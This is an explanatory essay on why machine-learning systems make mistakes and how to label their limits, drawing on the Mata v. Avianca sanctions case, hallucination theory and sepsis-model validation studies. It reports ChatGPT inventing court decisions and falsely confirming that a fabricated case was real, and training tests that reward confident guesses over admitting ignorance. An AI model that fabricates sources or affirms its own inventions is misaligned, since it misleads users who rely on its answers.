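# The fallibility of machine-learning systems and how to label their limits

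## What labelling the limits of a system means

A machine-learning system is a computer program that works from patterns in past examples instead of rules a programmer wrote. Its answers are estimates. Some are wrong, and a wrong answer often looks just like a right one. A limits label is any statement, mark or document that indicates where, how often or how badly such a system may be wrong. It can be a line of small print under a chat window, a percentage beside a diagnosis or a long technical report.

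OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, carried such a label on its home page in early 2023, when the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used it for legal research in *Mata v. Avianca*. His client, Roberto Mata, claimed he had been injured on a flight, and the airline had asked a federal court to dismiss the claim as too late. Schwartz had always worked in state courts, and his firm's research database gave him only limited access to federal decisions. He asked ChatGPT for cases that supported his side. It generated names, citations and favourable quotations, and six of the decisions in his brief did not exist. Peter LoDuca, a colleague admitted to practise in that court, signed and filed the brief without reading any of them. In his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them.

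Schwartz (2023) told the court in a sworn *Affidavit* that, when he used ChatGPT, he was "unaware of the possibility that its content could be false". Yet a notice on ChatGPT's home page read "May occasionally generate incorrect information". It was one of nine points there about what the product could and could not do, James Vincent reported in The Verge in May 2023. Vincent added that the same words would fit Wikipedia, Google or the front page of a newspaper. Schwartz's lawyers, Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger (2023), similarly argued in a *Memorandum of Law* that no reasonable person would gather from that sentence that the program could make up whole cases. They also said that fuller warnings appear the first time someone uses ChatGPT, but that Schwartz probably did not see them when he began his research because he had already tried the chatbot once or twice with his children.

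That was advocacy, and Castel did not believe all of Schwartz's account. Schwartz had searched for one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, without finding it, and did not disclose this in at least one submission to the court. The case shows that a vague notice did not stop an error, but we can't tell from this record whether a more specific one would have. Plausible but false statements from a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, are usually called hallucinations. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people respond to false answers from chatbots, cites a public database that listed 1,434 legal cases involving hallucinations by May 2026.

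### Why the output is an inference

A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. To train it, engineers run the function on past examples, compare each output with the recorded outcome, and adjust the values to bring the outputs closer to the record. After many rounds, they stop adjusting the values and run the function on new cases.

Suppose a clinic trains a model on five years of bookings to predict which patients will miss an appointment. Given the details of a booking for next Tuesday at ten (the patient's age, earlier absences, and the weeks between booking and visit), the model returns 0.3. At best, this means that about 30 in 100 bookings with similar details ended in an absence. Staff can check the appointment book to see whether the booking exists, but they can't look up whether the patient will miss the appointment because it hasn't happened yet.

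A language model makes predictions about text, as the clinic's model does about bookings. Engineers train it to predict which fragment comes next, and it answers a question by producing one fragment after another. As Maulsby and colleagues fairly put it in their brief, Schwartz thought he was using a search engine, but he was using a program that generates text from patterns in its training data, "with little regard for whether those responses are factual".

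Castel's findings about the *Varghese* opinion show what this kind of production looks like from the outside. The opinion corresponded to no real case, but each part had the form it would have in a real opinion. Its docket number belonged to another case, and its page reference pointed into a decision of a different court. The three judges on its panel were real, but only two of them sat on the court in question. The opinion also cited a real Supreme Court case, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, with the right volume number but the wrong series of law reports.

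Providers can reduce such errors by having the program retrieve documents before it answers, and many now do. The program still generates the wording of its answer, however, so it can attach a false statement to a real source. *Varghese* cited several genuine cases, with correct names and references, but those cases did not contain the words it quoted from them.

Schwartz's mistake about the kind of machine he was using also explains how he could dismiss his own failed search. Fortune (2023) reported that he told the hearing he had thought the site was getting its cases "from some source I did not have access to". Someone who believes that a program looks things up will blame a failed search on his own lack of access. If he knew that the program infers its answers, he would take the failed search as a sign that the case may not exist. A notice that the program "may occasionally" be incorrect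 does not correct the belief that it looks things up.

### Inconclusive, inscrutable and misguided evidence

The clinic's figure of 0.3 is what philosophers of technology call inconclusive evidence, which makes a conclusion more or less probable without establishing it. The term comes from *The ethics of algorithms* (Mittelstadt et al., 2016), which maps the moral problems that algorithms raise. In its account, an algorithm turns data into evidence for a conclusion, and a person or another program then acts on that conclusion. The problem Mittelstadt and colleagues call "inconclusive evidence leading to unjustified actions" arises between these two steps, when the action requires more certainty than the evidence provides.

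Suppose the clinic double-books every slot whose patient scores 0.3, and the model is as accurate as advertised. Out of 100 such patients, 30 stay away and 70 turn up to a double-booked slot. The manager treated "more likely than most to be absent" as "absent"; the model made no error that anyone could correct. *Common ethical challenges in AI*, a Council of Europe page that adapts the 2016 map for general readers, attributes the problem partly to using knowledge about a population to act on one person. It adds that a correlation may be spurious, and that even a strong one need not reveal a cause. If long waits go together with absences in the clinic's records, the manager cannot tell from the score alone whether shorter waits would bring patients in.

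Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues restated the problem in a 2021 paper, also titled *The Ethics of Algorithms*, after reviewing 118 newer articles. They stress that attention to indicators which are not causes can distract people from the causes. They add that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, makes a merely probable output more dangerous. They also reject the hope that more data will make inconclusive evidence conclusive, because a larger dataset can also produce more correlations where no real connection exists. Their general claim ("More data by themselves do not lead to greater accuracy") goes too far, since more cases drawn from the same population do reduce the part of the error that comes from chance. The claim holds where the data leave out something that matters. One of their examples is a model that predicts how hospital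 patients will fare from vital signs and past treatment results, but has no measure of a patient's will to live, which more records of the same kind would not supply.

Two neighbouring problems on the map call for different labels. Evidence is inscrutable when people cannot follow how the system got from the data to the conclusion, as when the clinic's manager sees 0.3 but cannot tell whether age or earlier absences drove it. Evidence is misguided when the data were poor, as they would be if receptionists at one branch had logged every telephone cancellation as an absence. The literature does not always keep these categories separate (Tsamados and colleagues count some effects of bad data under inconclusive evidence), but a person writing a label needs to. An account of which details weighed most helps with inscrutable evidence, and a note on where the records came from helps with misguided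 evidence. The manager still needs to know how often people with a score of 0.3 do come, because neither label removes the uncertainty in the score.

Unlike a probability, a chatbot's output usually does not show how uncertain it is. A language model assigns probabilities to the fragments of text it might produce next, but the reader sees only the finished sentence. The invented case *Varghese* appeared in the same even prose as a real case would have.

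### Who reads a label, and where it sits

Schwartz was a user, a person who acts on a system's answer in his own affairs or work. The clinic's manager is a decision-maker, a person who uses a system's output, or evidence about the system, to decide for or about others. A hospital board choosing between two diagnostic products is also a decision-maker, although its members may never see an output. A user wants to know whether to trust a particular answer, while a decision-maker wants to know how often the system errs across everyone it will affect, and for whom it errs most. The decision-maker needs this because the patients who find their slot taken never saw the score and had no chance to question it.

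Labels can sit in a document about the system, on the screen where people use it, or on the single answer.

Documents can hold the most detail about a system's limits. Timnit Gebru and colleagues, whom Tsamados and colleagues quote, modelled their approach on the electronics industry, where every component comes with a datasheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Such a document suits a buyer or a regulator, but it can be too much for someone in the middle of a task. Tsamados and colleagues warn that excessive information may make a system more opaque to its users.

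Anyone who opens the product sees a fixed label on its home page, but the label is the same for a question about a capital city as for a request for case law. The label also isn't included when someone copies an answer into another document. LoDuca had never seen ChatGPT when he signed a brief full of its text, and the judge received that text without anything from the home page.

A label on a single answer can be specific and can stay with the text. Vincent asked why ChatGPT could not recognise a request for factual citations and add a caution to check the sources. Doing so would require a reliable way to decide which answers need the caution. When Vincent asked ChatGPT whether it could detect text written by AI, it replied that it was "not foolproof". But when he then pasted in part of his own article and asked whether an AI had written it, ChatGPT said yes and added no caution.

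### Skepticism, verification and reliance

Wherever a label appears, it must affect the reader's thinking before it can change anything else. Blanchard and colleagues separate three responses that researchers often conflate. Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is checking the answer against another source. The reviewers count attempts separately from successes, since a person may check and still miss the error. Reliance is letting the answer affect a decision or action.

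Any of these can occur without the next. For example, a traveller asks an airline's chatbot how much luggage she may bring. She is skeptical of the figure because it seems generous, but she is in a hurry and relies on it without verifying it. Her brother verifies the figure on the airline's website, but the page is outdated and has the same mistake, so he relies on it too. Their father distrusts chatbots on principle and ignores the answer he gets, which happens to be right.

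Schwartz's search for *Varghese* belongs on this list because it was an attempt at verification that pointed to the error but did not change his reliance. He also typed "Is Varghese a real case" into ChatGPT, which replied that it was. This does not count as verification under the reviewers' definition, because ChatGPT is not another source. The timing of this question is disputed. His May affidavit suggested that he asked it before one of his filings, but in his June declaration he said he asked it after the court's order of 4 May, when he already suspected the answer. Castel treated the change of story as a sign of bad faith. Vincent, writing before the June declaration, took the question as a sign of early suspicion, but that reading no longer looks reliable.

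A reader can doubt an answer because of flaws in the answer itself or because of what they know about that type of content. *Varghese* had many visible flaws: Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish", the plaintiff's name and complaint change partway through, and the text breaks off without a conclusion. A reader who knew that chatbots tend to invent legal citations would also have had reason to doubt it. The home page did not mention this tendency. It carried a general, fixed notice that the system can err, the kind of label for which Blanchard and colleagues found the weakest and most mixed effects.

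A label should help people rely on a system appropriately, not just rely on it less. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Suppose a user gets 100 answers, 90 of them correct, and follows them all. She over-relies 10 times. If a warning makes her nervous and she rejects 30 answers without being able to tell which are wrong, on average 3 of those will be wrong and 27 right. Her over-reliance drops from 10 answers to 7, but the number she handles appropriately also drops, from 90 to 66. With a label that led her to reject only 12 answers, 8 of them wrong, she would handle 94 appropriately.

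### Informing the reader and protecting the provider

A provider may label its product's limits to help people use it well, or to have a warning to point to after something goes wrong. The same label can serve both purposes. A notice that ChatGPT did not search any legal database and might invent citations would have told Schwartz what he needed to know, and would have made it hard for his lawyers to argue that the warning was vague.

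How specific a label should be depends on whether it is meant to protect the provider or inform the reader. For protection, the best wording covers every possible error, never needs updating and doesn't put off customers, as in "May occasionally generate incorrect information." This breadth makes the label less useful to readers, because a warning that applies equally to every answer gives them no reason to check a particular one. Readers also can't learn from "occasionally" how often to expect errors. When Vincent asked for ten books on the history of measurement, two of the titles were invented. This was one informal trial, but a reader who had seen the result would be unlikely to call such errors occasional.

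Blanchard and colleagues add that the organisation that posts the disclaimer usually also advertises the product, and that advertising a tool as reliable or already vetted invites people to treat its output as checked. They also doubt that disclosure gives much legal cover. Schwartz remembered reading articles about the benefits of AI tools for law firms but did not remember the warnings.

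## Why machine-learning systems make mistakes

Anyone who wants to write a more useful label than "May occasionally generate incorrect information" needs to know why the system makes mistakes. More records would remove some errors, a different kind of record would remove others, and some will remain no matter what the provider does.

### Uncertainty that more records cannot remove

Suppose a lender has records of 100 past applicants who match on every recorded detail, and 70 of them repaid their loans. A prediction rule that uses only those details cannot distinguish the applicants who repaid from those who defaulted. Predicting repayment for all 100 gives 30 errors, the fewest such a rule can expect to make. Predicting default for all of them gives 70 errors, and predicting repayment for a random 70% gives 42 on average (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42).

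Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. The lender has both kinds. With 100 records, chance alone could easily put the observed repayment rate 9 percentage points too high or too low. With 10,000 records, that margin falls to about 1 point. The lender then knows that about 30 in 100 such applicants will default, but still can't tell which applicants they will be.

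"Irreducible" error is irreducible only given the information someone has recorded, so a new kind of information might reduce it. Suppose the lender finds out who had a steady job. Of the 60 who did, 57 repaid, and of the 40 who did not, 13 repaid. A rule that predicts repayment for people with steady jobs and default for the rest makes 3 + 13 = 16 errors instead of 30.

A chatbot can also make mistakes when a question is ambiguous. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning land lines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. The question doesn't specify which kind the user meant, but the chatbot could ask.

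A truthful label for the lender's system would read: "Of 100 applicants with this score, about 30 do not repay, and the recorded details do not show which." The label should not include a promise that the next version, trained on more of the same records, will do much better.

### Too few records, or the wrong ones

Suppose the clinic whose model predicts missed appointments has records of only 20 bookings by patients who needed an interpreter, 6 of which were missed. The observed rate is 30%, but a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 54% would fit such a small sample. If 600 out of 2,000 had been missed, the range would be 28% to 32%. The model may return 0.3 in both cases, so staff who see only the score can't tell how reliable it is. The label should therefore give the number of past cases behind an estimate.

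A large dataset can still leave people out. Suppose the clinic trained its model almost entirely on patients over 25, and the model returns 0.2 for everyone. Of the next 1,000 bookings, 950 are for older patients, who miss 190 of them, as predicted. The other 50 are for younger patients, who miss half. The model predicted 200 missed appointments and the clinic gets 215, which looks like a good forecast, but the prediction for younger patients was 30 percentage points too low. More records from older patients would not fix that error. A label that gave only the overall figure would be accurate but would mislead the manager about the under-25s. She needs a separate figure for each group, and a plain statement about any group with too few records to give one.

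Records can also be false or out of date. Large collections of text contain many factual errors, and Kalai and colleagues note that language models may reproduce them, though later training removes some, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) also mentions the age of the text, since a model cannot learn about events from text written before they happened. The date the provider stopped collecting text is one of the easiest facts to put on a label, and readers can use it to see which questions need a newer source.

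### When conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it is used on. Suppose the clinic starts sending text-message reminders, and absences among patients the model scores at 0.3 fall from 30 in 100 to 15. The model still returns 0.3 for these patients because nobody has retrained it. If the manager double-books their slots, 85 in 100 will now turn up, instead of 70.

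A user can cause distribution shift by giving a language model a prompt unlike its training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that some models may get "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" wrong because such questions may be rare in training text. Kalai and Vempala give a more extreme case, a text that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true continuation. Writers seldom stop halfway through a sentence to admit that they have no idea, so a model that imitates their text will probably supply some names.

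A provider can't truthfully give an error rate for conditions nobody has tested. It can state when and where it collected the test cases, what kinds of case they were, and which changes would make its figures unreliable. For the clinic, these changes would include reminders, a new booking system and a move to another district.

### Predicting the record instead of what matters

Engineers can train a model only on outcomes that someone has recorded. A lender that offers five-year loans wants to predict who will repay in full, but it would have to wait five years to find out. It therefore trains the model on a proxy target, a quicker measure that stands in for full repayment, in this case whether the borrower missed a payment in the first year. Suppose that 100 borrowers miss no payments in the first year, and 12 of them default later. A model that predicted the first year perfectly would score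 100% against first-year records but would still be wrong about whether those 12 would repay in full.

More testing against the same records would never reveal the problem, so the label has to name the recorded outcome. "Predicts whether a borrower will miss a payment in the first twelve months" is accurate, but readers could take "Predicts creditworthiness" to mean that the lender recorded creditworthiness, which it did not measure.

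Language models also start with a proxy target, because engineers first train them to predict text, not to state truths. Kalai and Vempala illustrate the difference with a made-up sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working well, because people often write those words together. But if the same program wrote whole sentences about what named people ate, where and when, nearly all of the sentences would be false, even though each word was a sensible prediction. Later training aims at better answers, but it often relies on tests that score a lucky guess above "I don't know".

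### Models that tie in testing

Two models can do equally well in testing but behave differently in use, because the training data and the test together do not specify which of several possible models the engineers will end up with. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

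Suppose that in the clinic's records, patients who waited more than six weeks for an appointment nearly always booked by telephone. Engineers train the model twice from different random starting values. One version relies on the length of the wait and the other on the telephone booking. Each correctly predicts 850 of the 1,000 bookings held back for testing, mostly the same ones. Then the clinic opens a booking website, and patients with long waits start to use it. The version that relies on waiting time still gives them a high score, while the other gives them a low one. The test could not have distinguished the two versions because it included hardly any patients with long waits who had booked another way.

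This makes distribution shift harder to plan for. Even if the manager knew that the website was coming, she could not tell from the test score of 85% which version she had bought. A truthful label gives figures only for the exact version tested, not for a retrained version with the same overall score. The provider could also train several versions, test them all on deliberately altered cases (such as long waits with online bookings) and publish how much the results differ.

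### Facts a language model has seen once

All these causes also affect language models. Kalai and Vempala proved that base models have another source of error, which would produce false statements even if the training text contained no errors and the world never changed. A base model is a language model that has gone through pretraining, in which it learns the patterns of a large body of text, but not post-training, the later stages that shape how it answers.

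The proof is about arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from a rule. By contrast, the rules of arithmetic determine that 572 is smaller than 120,523, and a model can learn those rules from other examples.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 80 million are about people whose birthdays appear more than once, such as celebrities. The other 20 million are about people whose birthdays appear only once, perhaps in an obituary.

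About 20% of new statements from the same source should give a birthday that is not in the training text. This estimate comes from setting aside one training statement at a time and checking whether the rest of the text contains the same birthday. It doesn't if that birthday appears only once, which is the case for 20 million of the 100 million statements. This method of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing.

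In the next step, Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability appear, on average, equally often in real text. Elsewhere, calibration means that stated confidence matches how often answers are correct. If a model only repeated birthdays from its training text, those birthdays would make up 100% of its output but only 80% of new text. A calibrated model must therefore produce birthdays it has not seen about 20% of the time.

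But nothing in the training text separates the right date for an unseen person from the 364 wrong ones. Of the 20% of the model's birthday statements that concern unseen people, only about one in 365 will be right by luck. The model's error rate on birthdays is therefore close to 20%, the share of birthday statements that appear only once in the training text.

The original proof covers a model that produces text without being asked anything. Kalai and colleagues extended it in 2025 to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". Their bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

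error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

*s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, *w* is the number of wrong answers available for each question, *N* is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. With the birthday figures, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% minus δ. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone would be 0.90, and the bound would be useless. The same theorem describes a calibrated method whose error rate is only slightly higher than *s*, so a much stronger bound is impossible in this setting.

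Pretraining should leave a base model roughly calibrated, because it adjusts the model to make real text as probable as possible. If the model gave too much total probability to the statements it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down slightly would improve its score, so training would not yet have reached its best point. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the calibration error δ to be small after pretraining. They also reprint an OpenAI chart in which the base version of GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the version after further training is less so.

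Kalai and Vempala make several simplifying assumptions:

- The training documents contain no false statements, and each contains at most one fact of the relevant kind.
- The documents are independent draws from a source that does not change.
- Plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber facts.
- No unseen fact is much more likely than the others.

Real text violates the first two, and according to both papers, dropping such idealisations would probably raise error rates. Regular habits lower them. If somebody eats the same lunch in the same place every day, a model can learn the pattern and will make fewer errors about that lunch.

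The word "fact" also has a narrow meaning in this work. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on the same framework, points out that a statement counts as a fact if the source of the training text can produce it. A model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia does not contain, even a true one. The bound is therefore about truth only if the source contains all the relevant facts and nothing false.

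Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship between hallucinations, facts that appear only once in the training data, and miscalibration. They did not treat the bound relating them as an equation with fixed coefficients, because the coefficients varied widely with model type, size and data. The direction of the relationship is better supported than any particular number, so a provider should not count the rare facts in its training text and publish the result as an error rate. This is also because the products people use have gone through post-training, and many can search the web.

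The bound does not cover facts that appear often in training text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts birthdays with the capitals of countries, which appear many times and which models rarely get wrong. A provider could truthfully warn readers that the system is more likely to be wrong about details that few sources mention, such as the dates of private individuals or items from the minutes of a town meeting. Readers would still have to guess how often a given detail appears in the training text.

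The bound also does not explain one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, the invented reference. Books and articles are usually mentioned in many places (on their authors' web pages, in indexes and in other people's references), so few of them should appear only once in a model's training data. The same is probably true of published court decisions, which later decisions cite, so the bound is a poor explanation for the invented case *Varghese*.

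Kalai and colleagues suggest that errors in references may come from the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Their 2025 paper gives a clearer example of a model poorly suited to its task. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

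A more general theorem, from Kalai and colleagues, covers both kinds of error. It uses a test in which a model has to sort statements, half of them true and half false. Any language model can do this if a statement is counted as true whenever the model gives it more probability than each false statement would get if they split all the probability equally. Each false statement counted as true adds at least twice as much to the model's rate of false output as to its sorting error. After corrections for calibration and for the number of true statements, the model's rate of false output is therefore at least about twice its sorting error. A model might sort badly because the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, or because it represents the material badly, as with letters.

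### Whether hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues that no language model can ever be free of hallucination, and proves a theorem to this effect with a method that Georg Cantor used to compare infinite sets. The proof can be pictured as a table with a row for every language model at every stage of its training and a column for every possible question. Each cell holds that model's answer to that question. The paper defines the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from the first model's, the answer to question 2 differs from the second model's, and so on down the diagonal. Every model is then wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question also differs from the answers of all the models in earlier rows, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

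The proof works for any architecture and any training data. But it defines the correct answers to make the models fail, so it does not show that they fail on any question someone would ask. Infinitely many failures can also be rare in practice. A system that failed on all questions longer than a million words, and only on those, would have infinitely many failures, but no user would ever encounter one. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) takes this position in its title.

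Xu and colleagues define a hallucination as any output other than the single correct one they allow for each question. By that standard, "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever the question has an answer. They prove that no computable system can answer every possible question correctly, which is a weaker claim than most readers would take from the paper's title.

Other impossibility proofs rest on different ideas. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) offers one, and describes an earlier argument, based on the theorems of Gödel and Turing, as more about the impossibility of checking every fact in real time than about the limits of inference.

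Kalai and colleagues answer the claim that hallucination is inevitable with a simple counterexample. Their system answers questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it never states a falsehood. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the 2025 paper, makes the more general point that a model can abstain when uncertain. The page also acknowledges that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. Despite the title of their paper, Kalai and Vempala also wrote that their bound "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", since post-training can reduce hallucinations if developers accept a less calibrated model.

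The reply succeeds on the usual definition of hallucination, but its counterexample, a system with a short list of stored answers, would be of little use for work such as legal research. A system that abstained on every question would also avoid hallucination. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) therefore examines how large a class of questions a system can be guaranteed to answer correctly if it must never hallucinate.

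To be useful, a system has to decline the questions it would get wrong and answer the rest, and so far systems do this imperfectly. When Kalai and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5-mini 4,326 factual questions for their 2026 paper, it declined to answer 63% of them and still got 21% wrong.

Given the dispute, "all AI systems hallucinate" is a poor excuse to put on a label. Providers partly choose how often their systems answer instead of abstaining. Readers can judge that choice if a provider publishes the share of questions its system answers and the share of those answers that are wrong.

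### Why the errors are hard to see

Grammar, spelling and a polite tone follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a language model learns them well. A fact that appears only once follows no such pattern, so the model can get it wrong in a well-written sentence. A reader who doesn't look the fact up can judge only how the sentence is written.

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, without a web search. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were plausible but wrong (one body with those initials is the Production Guild of Great Britain). For the 2025 paper, they had asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, none of them in autumn,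 when his birthday falls. Someone who asked only once would have seen one date in the requested format, with no sign that it was a guess.

These examples were picked to make a point, so they cannot be used to estimate how often wording reveals an error. Sometimes it does, as in the garbled legal analysis in *Varghese*. But fluent wording is not evidence that an answer is right, and a label can include this caution.

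Trigram language models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from only the two words before it. Kalai and Vempala remark that hallucination was not a major problem for these models because they mostly produced gibberish. Readers could easily see their errors. As models improved, obvious errors declined faster than factual ones, so readers lost a warning sign that the text might be wrong.

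A numerical score doesn't show how reliable it is either. A 0.3 from the clinic's model looks the same whether it is based on 20 past bookings or 2,000, and whether or not the reminders have made it out of date. The clinic can detect errors only by comparing scores with what patients do, and its own actions may change what they do. If receptionists phone every patient with a high score and most of them turn up, the clinic can't tell whether the calls worked or the scores were wrong. To find out, it would have to skip the calls for some of those patients and compare the two groups.

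## Measuring how often a system is wrong

A town council might plan to put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about benefits, with a label that says how often the answers are wrong. To get that figure, staff would decide what counts as an error, collect questions like the ones residents will ask, and count the errors in the chatbot's answers. They would then work out how much of the result could be due to chance, repeat the count for each group of residents and each kind of question, and check the figure again once the chatbot is running.

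### Deciding what to count

Suppose the chatbot correctly tells a resident that she qualifies for an allowance but leaves out the deadline for claiming it. A grader who looks only for false statements will pass the answer, but one who asks whether the resident would get her money will fail it. Staff should write down how to grade such cases before they see any answers, and the label should state the rule they used.

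Evaluators should also count refusals separately. A chatbot that gets 10 of 200 questions wrong and declines to answer 100 is wrong on 5% of the questions but in 10% of the answers it gave. Someone who has received an answer needs the second figure. In Kalai and colleagues' test of GPT-5-mini, the 21% of questions it got wrong made up about 57% of the answers it gave.

The best test questions are a random sample of those residents have already asked by email and phone. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, instead generated more than 22,000 questions about public services and compared chatbots' answers with the government's website. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, many answers were correct, but quality varied, particularly on specialised or less common questions. A council that tested only its most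 common questions would probably underestimate how often its system is wrong.

Asking a system each question once may not be enough to measure how often it is wrong. HealthDay (2026) reported that Mesut Cicek and colleagues asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each of more than 700 scientific claims was true. For several claims, it answered "true" five times and "false" five times, so a single attempt would have scored those claims right or wrong by luck.

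Repeating the same questions is no substitute for asking new ones. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026, which comes to about 7,700 answers if none were missing. Treating these as 7,700 independent cases would greatly overstate the precision of the results, because the answers cover only 22 questions.

### How much could be luck

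Suppose the council tests 200 questions, the chatbot answers them all, and 10 answers are wrong. Another 200 questions might have produced 6 errors or 15. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, calculated by a method that would capture it in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small counts. With *p* for the observed rate, *n* for the number of cases and *z* = 1.96, its two ends are:

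(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 10 errors in 200 answers, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate is (0.0596 ± 0.0317)/1.0192, or 2.7% to 9.0%. The label could say "about 5% of answers were wrong in a test of 200 questions; the true rate is probably between 3% and 9%".

A test with no errors does not show that the error rate is zero. A system with a true error rate of 1% would still answer 300 questions correctly about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), so a perfect score on 300 questions is consistent with an error rate of about 1%. For error-free tests of other sizes, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives roughly the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence. If residents ask 50,000 questions a year, an error rate of 1% means 500 wrong answers.

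Breaking the result down into groups makes each sample smaller. If 20 of the 200 questions were in Polish and the chatbot got 3 of those wrong, the observed rate is 15%, three times the overall rate, but the interval runs from 5.2% to 36%. Even if Polish questions were no harder than the rest, a group of 20 would contain 3 or more errors about one time in 13. Staff who looked at 13 groups of this size should expect about one such result by chance.

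The council should keep the figure but test more Polish questions before it says whether the chatbot is worse in Polish. If the chatbot got 30 of 200 wrong, the error rate would still be 15%, but the interval would narrow to 11–21%. Until then, the label can give the count, "3 of 20", which shows the sample size.

These intervals account only for chance in drawing the sample, not for a badly chosen sample, errors in the recorded right answers, or a change in conditions after the test.

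### A developer's figure in other hospitals

Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model gives each patient a risk score and issues an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses. Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

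*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and found an AUC of 0.63. At the hospital's own threshold, the model caught 33% of the 2,552 stays with sepsis and raised false alarms in 17% of the others, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. That is roughly 840 cases caught, 1,710 missed and 6,100 false alarms.

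Part of the gap arose because the two analyses counted errors differently. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used a clinical definition. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong but calls its definition of sepsis imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so using the orders can make a model more accurate without giving anyone an early warning.

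Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, and the new version outperformed the old one at every site. By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

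Hospitals still needed to test the new version locally. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss far more cases than it expected. At these settings, 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis, depending on the site.

The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises against using first-hour scores for patients without a blood count, so the researchers excluded anyone who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of the total. A label that gives only the 60% should at least identify the excluded patients.

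In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the unadjusted second version in two ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays around Boston. They first evaluated it by patient, as most studies do. For patients who developed sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else they used the highest score of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with about 6 false alerts for every true one.

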